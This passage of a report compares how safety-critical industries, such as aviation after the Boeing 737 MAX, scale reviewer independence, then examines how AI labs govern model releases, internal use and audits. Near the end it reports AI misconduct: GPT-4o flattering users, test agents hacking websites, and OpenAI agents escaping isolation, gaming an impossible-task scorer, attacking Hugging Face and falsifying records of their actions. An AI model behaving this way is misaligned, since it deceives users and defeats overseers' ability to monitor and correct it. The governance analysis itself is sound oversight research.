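Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to set a program's level before the software work begins. If that process puts a dangerous program at level C, the developers can meet all 62 objectives and still give the program too little scrutiny.

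### Nuclear designs, medical devices and bank models

US nuclear regulation has a single tier of independence requirements, where the other schemes have several. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules applies to equipment that prevents or limits serious accidents. Someone other than the original designer must check each design, but the checker may work for the same organisation. Quality assurance staff must report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Design changes need controls comparable to those for the original design.

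One step may be enough because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also refuse a licence. But the owner of an operating plant can make some changes without asking the regulator first if its own evaluation shows that they meet certain criteria, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. So even in the nuclear industry, the owner's evaluation decides whether the regulator reviews a change before it is made.

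The EU's rules for medical devices require outside review from a fairly low level of risk. A manufacturer can itself declare that its device meets the rules for most Class I devices, such as ordinary wheelchairs. It can't sell a Class IIa, IIb or III device in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess devices. For Class IIa, the notified body may examine the technical documents for only a sample of similar products, while for Class III it examines them for every device.

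The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. Notified bodies must now also make unannounced visits.

US bank regulators rely least on fixed steps. Banks use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, and regulators expect these models to face "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who can get something changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made this depend on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The people who validated a model generally shouldn't have built it, used it or had a stake in whether it was found valid. If they found serious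 deficiencies, the bank shouldn't use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the earlier guidance in April 2026. People who challenge a model now need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

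The change is partly in emphasis, since the 2011 guidance also judged independence by results and let developers do some of the validation under independent review. A bank with an excellent small team can now worry less about reporting lines. But rigour is harder for outsiders to check, because they have to redo some of the work, whereas they can check a reporting line in minutes.

The OCC, which regulates national banks, says that its *Model Risk Management* guidance (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, but the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. In the meantime, a bank that buys the invoice agent has to decide for itself how independent the reviewer should be.

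### What the scales have in common

| Scheme | What raises the step | Who must be separate | Can the reviewer block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Worse consequences or a higher SIL, plus novelty and complexity | Another person, then another department, then another organisation | No, recommends acceptance or rejection |
| IEC 61511 | Nothing | At least one senior person from outside the design team | No, but start-up requires an assessment |
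| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and difficulty of control | Another person, then someone with another boss, then another department | No, recommends acceptance or rejection |
| DO-178C | Worst effect on the aircraft | Another person, for more tasks at each level | Quality assurance staff can have faults corrected, and the regulator can refuse approval |
| US nuclear rules | Whether the equipment matters for safety | Another person or group, possibly in the same organisation | The regulator can refuse a licence |
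| EU medical devices | The device's class | Nobody for most of Class I, then an outside body | Yes, by refusing the certificate |
| US bank models (2026) | The model's importance and inherent risk | Experts with sufficient independence | Should have enough influence to force changes, but the guidance isn't enforceable |

Reviewers who are further from the builders don't necessarily have more power to block their work. An independent organisation under IEC 61508 is far removed from the builders but only makes a recommendation, while quality assurance staff on an aircraft program can insist on a correction even though they may work in the same building as the developers. In most of these industries, a public authority holds the veto, and the company's own reviewers prepare the evidence for that authority.

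Irreversibility plays a small part in how these industries scale independence. IEC 61508 treats it as part of severity, with temporary loss of function in the lowest category and permanent injury in the next. ISO 26262 and DO-178C do the same implicitly, because the deaths at the top of their scales are permanent. ISO 26262's controllability score measures whether a driver can avoid harm in the moment, not whether anyone can repair it later. The nuclear and bank rules don't grade irreversibility separately.

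The EU's medical device rules take irreversibility into account. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Implants also tend to fall in higher classes, since removing one requires surgery. But Class IIa software already needs review by a notified body, so irreversibility leads to a deeper review but not a more independent reviewer.

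None of these scales has a separate step for a decision that the company can't take back. There was little need for one, because an airline can ground an aircraft, a carmaker can recall a car, and a bank can stop using a model. The worst harm may be the same whether a company runs a powerful AI model on its own servers or publishes the weights, so a scale based on severity would assign the same reviewer to both decisions.

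### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's scale is among the most detailed, but it failed on the 737 MAX because Boeing wrongly rated a fault in its MCAS software as "major" instead of "catastrophic". The lower rating allowed a much weaker design. US rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out software that relied on one sensor. The rules also permit a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one.

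Boeing tested its four-second estimate of pilots' reactions in a simulator, but in conditions that were too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the tail without the other effects of a failed sensor. In both accidents, the bad readings also set off several warnings at once, including violent shaking of the control column. When a pilot used the trim switches to correct the aircraft, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

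The FAA, which was supposed to be the distant reviewer, had delegated much of the work. The law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on the FAA's behalf. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these engineers at Boeing, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under the new arrangement, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

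For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated to Boeing 28 of 87 certification plans, the documents that set out how the manufacturer will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In effect, review moved plan by plan from a separate organisation to other people within Boeing, while the aircraft's software was becoming more dangerous. Boeing had meanwhile increased how far the MCAS software could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the increase but key certification engineers did not.

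Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. The House committee's investigators obtained the record of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact" and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

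The engineers who acted for the FAA were under pressure too, and many didn't feel free to act as a regulator would. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed the MCAS rating, and some of the engineers may never have seen the evidence against that rating.

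There are good arguments for letting a manufacturer's staff check many details of an aircraft, but they are weaker arguments for letting the manufacturer decide which details count as dangerous. An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective overall, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't have brought more rigorous scrutiny. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft far better than most FAA staff could.

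Congress largely took this view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve each new person a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Supervisors who unduly pressure these people can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including later changes to it. For the most critical design features, the FAA can't delegate its findings until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will react, such as the four seconds Boeing allowed for pilots to respond to MCAS.

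The Act couldn't remove all of the dependence. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving less room for retaliation. The arrangement now met most of the formal tests of independence, but the unit's members were still Boeing employees, and managers could still punish them through their pay or layoff rankings.

### Why a good scale fails with a bad grade

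The car industry requires someone from outside the builders' department to review every grade. That rule might have changed the outcome for the MAX, but Boeing arguably already had such people, and they reported to its managers. A reviewer therefore also needs the evidence that could change the grade, such as Boeing's simulator results and its plan to give MCAS more power.

The builders usually know best what could go wrong, so an outsider couldn't grade the system alone. The builders can propose the grade and give their reasons, as long as someone who doesn't answer to them can raise it. A rule that reviewers may raise a grade alone but need agreement from someone more senior to lower it would also protect against a builder who argues persistently for an easier review. It would lead to some unnecessary reviews, because a nervous reviewer could raise every grade.

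The MAX also exposes a weakness in scales that rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Boeing's four-second assumption, the car standard's score for control and an AI company's statement that "a human approves every large payment" are all predictions about how people will behave. If the invoice agent's customer confirms 300 payments a day, they may start confirming them without checking. Builders tend to base these predictions on how they would behave themselves, in a quiet office, when they know a fault is coming.

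### What carries over to AI

These scales depend on knowing how often a system fails, which AI companies mostly don't know. Engineers have failure rates for mechanical and electrical parts from long use, but nobody has them for a model released last week. Testing alone would take about 340,000 years to show with 95% confidence that such a model met aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

But nobody runs such tests for aircraft software either. The IEC definitions separate random hardware failures, which occur at rates engineers can predict, from systematic failures, such as a mistake in the specification, which don't. For software, the older industries therefore rely on careful methods and independent checks. Most faults in an AI model are systematic in this sense, so the lack of a failure rate is a reason to keep the scales and add more separate review.

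The more important gap is that a reviewer can compare ordinary safety software with a written specification, whereas an AI system's specification lies partly in its training data, and no one can check the trained system line by line. Its behaviour may also be hard to predict in situations the data didn't cover. An assessor from another organisation would face the same obstacle as a colleague of the builders, so independence alone won't close this gap. Lundteigen considers that the current IEC 61508 doesn't permit AI in safety functions. Standards bodies are working on the problem and published a technical report in 2024 on ways to use AI in these functions.

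AI designs also change faster than those in the older industries. The 737 MAX was a version of a fifty-year-old design, while an AI company may replace its model several times a year. A full assessment by another organisation every time would be expensive, and the sales team would press for exceptions. A possible compromise is to follow the nuclear rule, under which design changes get controls comparable to those for the original design. The invoice agent would then need the same kind of reviewer for a new model as for its first one, but no reviewer for a change of button colour.

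An assessor can visit a chemical plant for just two days because the profession has learned over time what to look for. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that anybody could safely use them to prevent accidents. IEC 61508 followed only in 1998. An AI company that hires an independent organisation today may get reviewers who are still inventing their methods. In some areas the company's own staff will be more competent reviewers, and an outsider could do more good by checking their work than by doing a new review from scratch.

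There is also little evidence that any of these scales prevents accidents. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but conclude that little is known about whether the software standards work. Airliners also have trained pilots, backup systems and public investigations of every crash. An AI company that copied only the table of reviewers would be copying one of several safeguards that nobody has tested separately.

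Even so, the table in IEC 61508 would be fairly easy to adapt. An AI company would have to write its own categories of harm, since some harms, such as a forged invoice, involve no injury, and add some above "very many deaths". Novelty, complexity and a lack of experience are already reasons to choose a more independent assessor, and all three usually apply to a new AI model. The company could add irreversibility to that list. If it put the invoice agent in the second row, the reviewer would come from another department. An independent organisation would have to review a model that could help to kill very many people, whether or not the company published the weights.

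For models whose worst harm lies between these two, the required independence of the reviewer would depend on irreversibility. If such a model belonged in the third row and resembled an earlier one, a separate department could review it while it ran on the company's own servers. Before publishing the weights, the company would need a review by an independent organisation.

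## How AI companies divide the roles

The leading AI companies have no equivalent of the table in IEC 61508. Their published policies require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but the same few executives usually decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes furthest in changing who decides, but the change depends partly on which argument the company uses, not only on how much harm the model could do.

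### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months assessing catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic's specialists write the draft, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

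The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans for further development or release go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of independent trustees who are supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The directors can therefore read the internal comments only after the executives have decided.

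The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. For example, the report might concede that a model would help some criminals but argue that a rival's model already helps them just as much. An extra check is useful here because every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, they all go ahead. However, the executives could avoid the extra approval by basing their case mainly on something else, such as their safeguards.

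According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that unconditional promise with a promise to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Anthropic's own staff judge whether either condition holds.

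### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic's policy requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A complete public report therefore needs no external review, even if the model is very dangerous. This is presumably because anyone can criticise a complete report, although readers still can't rerun the tests.

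The Trust can also request a review at any time, a power Anthropic (2026) added in April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust hadn't used this power for the August report and thinks it should at least use it for the next one.

Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and their revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, but the Trust must approve the choice.

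The timing of the external review is a weaker point, because executives have normally made their decision by the time reviewers publish their comments. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust finish theirs.

### A threshold that no model has crossed

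Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of AI, that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

It is hard to judge whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, when the threshold had a different wording, Anthropic said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it changed the wording again. If AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed. It argues that such a trend could continue without accelerating. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer,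 who judge whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, also propose changes like this one to its wording, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

METR, an outside group, soon questioned the judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

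Five days later, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day before this filing, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner says both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

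But the rule on external review refers to a model that crosses the threshold. Read literally, it would let Anthropic announce that it has met the threshold and still publish a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 without an outside reviewer. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. Anthropic has so far shared more than this reading requires, giving METR a private version of the August report and a lot of internal data. It could make the rule match its practice by letting the company-wide finding trigger the review.

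Mowshowitz expects AI companies to reword or otherwise get around their thresholds when a model crosses one but seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't technically crossed one. If so, the written thresholds matter less than the judgement of the executives who apply them.

### Executives with two jobs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for one person. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions on developing and releasing models, checks major contracts, oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, and receives reports of violations. The policy does not bar the officer from also leading research.

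In 2024, the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, according to the website AI Productivity. He replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish in November 2026: "I lead much of our safety work". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives McCandlish's title as chief architect. In the three lines model, a chief scientist belongs to the first line, with the builders.

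There is a case for having the chief scientist also manage risk. A chief scientist understands the models better than almost any risk manager could, and can redirect researchers and computing power to a safety problem the same day. Colleagues may also accept a delay more readily from someone who wants the research to succeed.

However, a chief scientist who approves a model is approving the work of their own department. Experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest this could bias even someone who sincerely wants to be fair. Anthropic could keep most of the benefits by leaving a scientist in the post and adding a separate executive to monitor risk, which the EU's Code calls for but Anthropic's policy doesn't currently require.

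The policy protects employees who report a violation. They can do so anonymously or go to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach a board member. But these channels don't cover an officer who is honestly too optimistic about a model, because that isn't a violation.

That leaves the board and the Trust to notice. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left it the same year to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company, but a trustee who may later want a job there has a reason to be. A simple remedy would be to bar trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the Trust.

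In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing for its stock market listing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its approval is therefore a useful check on the executives' motives, but probably a weaker one on their technical judgement.

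### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff write up a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, reviews the write-up and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

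OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews risks but has no veto, while the board committee has more power. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the committee, didn't join the board of the new for-profit company, which gives him some distance from the people who gain most from a launch. However, the committee works part-time and can stop a release only if it hears about it in time.

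The framework has two levels of danger. A model that reaches "High" in areas such as hacking or biology needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The decision stays with the chief executive at both levels.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic makes a similar comparison with competitors but requires its board and the Trust to approve it, while OpenAI relies mainly on public disclosure.

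Executives sometimes block a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Altman had recently supported calls for the industry to slow down, so a launch that week would have been unusually embarrassing. The decision is good evidence that the process can stop a model, but weaker evidence that it would do so under ordinary circumstances.

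### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as the ability to help substantially with a serious cyberattack. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before release. An earlier version of the framework named three internal councils that might do this kind of review. A council can bring together more expertise than one executive, but outsiders can't tell who would be accountable for a bad decision.

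Microsoft's February 2025 framework starts with a quick screening. A model that shows early signs of a dangerous ability gets a deeper assessment, and staff then recommend whether to deploy it. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the decision. Microsoft also places the process under its internal audit department and its board. An auditor can check whether a delegate approved something an executive should have seen.

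Under Meta's framework from the same month, the research or product team and a wider group of reviewers examine the remaining risk. A leadership team may then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. This process covers catastrophic risks and is separate from Meta's automated product reviews.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relies on "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as weapons or loss of control. Naming owners is a good start, but an owner who works under the head of a product can't easily refuse a launch. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk's statement that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company needs a safety department, though its other researchers should also see safety as part of their job. The bystander experiments by Darley, Latané and Moriarty point the same way.

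| Company and date of policy | Who challenges the evidence | Who decides | Who stands above the decision | What changes with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Other employees, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, informed afterwards | Board and Trust must approve arguments based on competitors, and some reports need external review |
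| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, which can reverse the decision | Safeguards start during development at the highest level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Reviewers of the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named | A safety case becomes necessary |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | A deeper assessment becomes necessary |
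| Meta, February 2025 | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Nobody named | More safeguards, or no release |
| xAI, August 2025 | Nobody named | Nobody named for the final decision | Nobody named | More safeguards |

A company may have safeguards that are omitted from its public policy. Google's board, for example, could overrule any of its councils. But an engineer at Google couldn't learn from the framework where to appeal an approval.

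None of the six companies requires a separate approval from a more independent reviewer before it publishes a model's weights. Staff consider irreversibility only when they estimate the harm, so the same people who approve access through the company's own servers could also approve publishing the weights.

### Models that stay inside the company

Approval before release does little about a model that the company never releases. Anthropic's August report covers two such models. Mowshowitz says one of them, Model 2, is for internal use only and is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

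Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This includes any model doing large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses these greater risks. The next full report examines how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

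The 30 days run from that finding, not from the day employees start using the model. If the builders take two months to recognise how capable it is, the public analysis may appear three months after the model began to write code for its successor. Anthropic does have a review before internal use, which its *Risk Report* (2026) covers in a separate section. Because a flaw can pass into the next model, this review matters more than the later publication and has the greater need for someone from outside the research team.

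Google DeepMind has extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's strictest rules cover development too, but they apply only at its "Critical" level, so a model one level below can in principle do a lot of internal work without triggering them.

Even a review before internal use can come too late, because the model has to run in tests first. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which AI systems had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when the troubles at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A company could reduce this risk by having a security engineer from another team approve the test environment before a new model runs in it. That would take a few hours and not delay the release.

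### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model, a new personality, and users soon found it absurdly flattering. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later said it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

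Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update anyway, and a week later it called this the wrong decision. The *New York Times* has since reported that OpenAI chose this version because users were more likely to come back to it daily.

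OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The decision was therefore easy to reverse. But ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users, and restoring the old version couldn't undo the consequences for anyone who had quit a job or stopped a treatment on the model's advice.

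The Safety Advisory Group wasn't designed to catch this. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and it doesn't track flattery. A product that does a little harm to many people may therefore never reach the reviewers with the most authority.

OpenAI promised to formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block the launch. Testers' impressions could also be grounds for blocking, even when the user trials looked good. It would also build tests for flattery, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates. These were the right changes to make, but OpenAI didn't say publicly who could block a launch, and a tester with vague doubts still has to convince that person.

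It would be better for a vague doubt to delay a launch than to stop it for good. Testers who try enough updates will often feel that something is off, and most of these feelings may not point to a real problem. If two testers independently dislike a model's manner, the builders could have a week to turn the complaint into a test, for example by giving the model 200 bad business plans and counting how many it praises. OpenAI had made about five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in the year before, so delaying one of them by a week would have done little harm.

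### Low scores and missing auditors

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded these twelve policies on how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from any of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

The graders took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where risk officers and auditors are normal, so a company that controls risk well in some other way would get little credit. The scores also measure written promises, so a company could gain points by announcing a risk officer and then ignoring that person, as some banks may have done after the Dodd-Frank Act. Some of the policies have changed since they were graded, Anthropic's the most. The scores are better evidence of what outsiders can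 hold companies to than of how safe the companies are.

The low marks for internal audit deserve more attention than the missing job titles, because a recent case shows what an auditor could do. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for 11 months in a system used by contractors, who had 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. In its August report, Anthropic downgraded a verdict on its safeguards that it had published in February.

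An approver can't weigh a gap that the draft leaves out. Another expert on biological weapons might not have helped either, since the question was whether the filter was switched on. An internal auditor could have checked whether each safeguard listed in the February report was running on every system. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure, which it could probably have kept quiet. Its policy requires regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check, but the outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

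Gomez and colleagues' proposal of December 2025, meant to fill this gap, sets out four choices for a company that wants internal auditors: what the auditors examine, whether they are employees or hired from a firm, how often they work, and how much secret information they can see. A mixed team looks best for most AI developers, since a company may hesitate to show hired auditors how it trains its models. Employees would check the safeguards continuously, and outsiders would repeat a sample of those checks.

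An auditor has to report to someone who will act on the findings. An auditor who reports to the chief science officer is little more than another adviser to the builders, while one who reports to a board committee can tell the directors about a problem, such as a missing filter, before the executives have agreed on how to describe it.

### Should executives have the last word?

The companies have a reasonable case for leaving the decision with their executives. A reviewer looks for dangers, but somebody also has to consider the patients a model might help and the attacks it might prevent. An executive can weigh the risks against these benefits and is clearly accountable for the result. Reviewers with vetoes might also refuse too often.

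Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that a leading company can improve the others' practices by example. He says that when recruits tell rivals they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the rivals become more interested in that practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

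The critics reply that outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. An executive who may change the rules when they become burdensome isn't really bound by them. The argument about competition is also hard to disprove, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had waited.

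Amodei partly agrees. In the same essay, he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. These proposals suggest that he does not think executives' judgement is enough.

Both sides could accept a smaller change. Anthropic already sends its internal critics' comments to the board, but only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. If a reviewer formally objects, the comments could go to the board before that approval, and the executives would need the board's agreement to proceed. NASA's technical authorities already work roughly this way. The executives would still decide most cases alone, and the board would need to study only those where someone who had checked the evidence thought the executives were wrong.

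## Outside reviewers and what the law requires

A company can overrule its own reviewers without anyone outside knowing. An external reviewer works for someone else, may have tested rival models, and can sometimes publish its disagreement. METR did so when it questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research. An external reviewer can also examine several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to companies' most capable internal models and told how the companies used and monitored AI.

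However, those companies also approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. An external reviewer normally sees what the developer agrees to show, for as long as the developer allows, and can't stop a launch. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

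### Four levels of assurance

"An outside firm has checked this model" could describe four days of testing or a year with full access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such reviews apart:

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information | Heavy | Mainly what one system is like | Yes, the best of current practice |
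| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Less | How well the company as a whole manages risk | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Deeper | Little | The same, with fewer assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | Deepest | Least | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The recommended level therefore rises with a developer's technical lead, which only roughly indicates how much harm a particular decision could do.

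The two upper levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible, so no auditor can currently rule out that a developer is hiding something serious, even if both are honest. A clean AAL-1 report means that a competent outsider found no problem in what the company showed them.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would also require them to disclose financial ties. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the other way. The developer would normally still pay, though Brundage and colleagues want others to explore alternatives urgently. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, like the invoice agent's risk claims with their expiry dates.

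Some of the people behind the proposal work for AI evaluation organisations that would gain from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The scale is still worth considering, but someone outside those organisations should decide which level a launch needs.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented outside review of 2026 examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, investigate at its offices.

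METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, but some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Around 700 agents joined the attack. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small.

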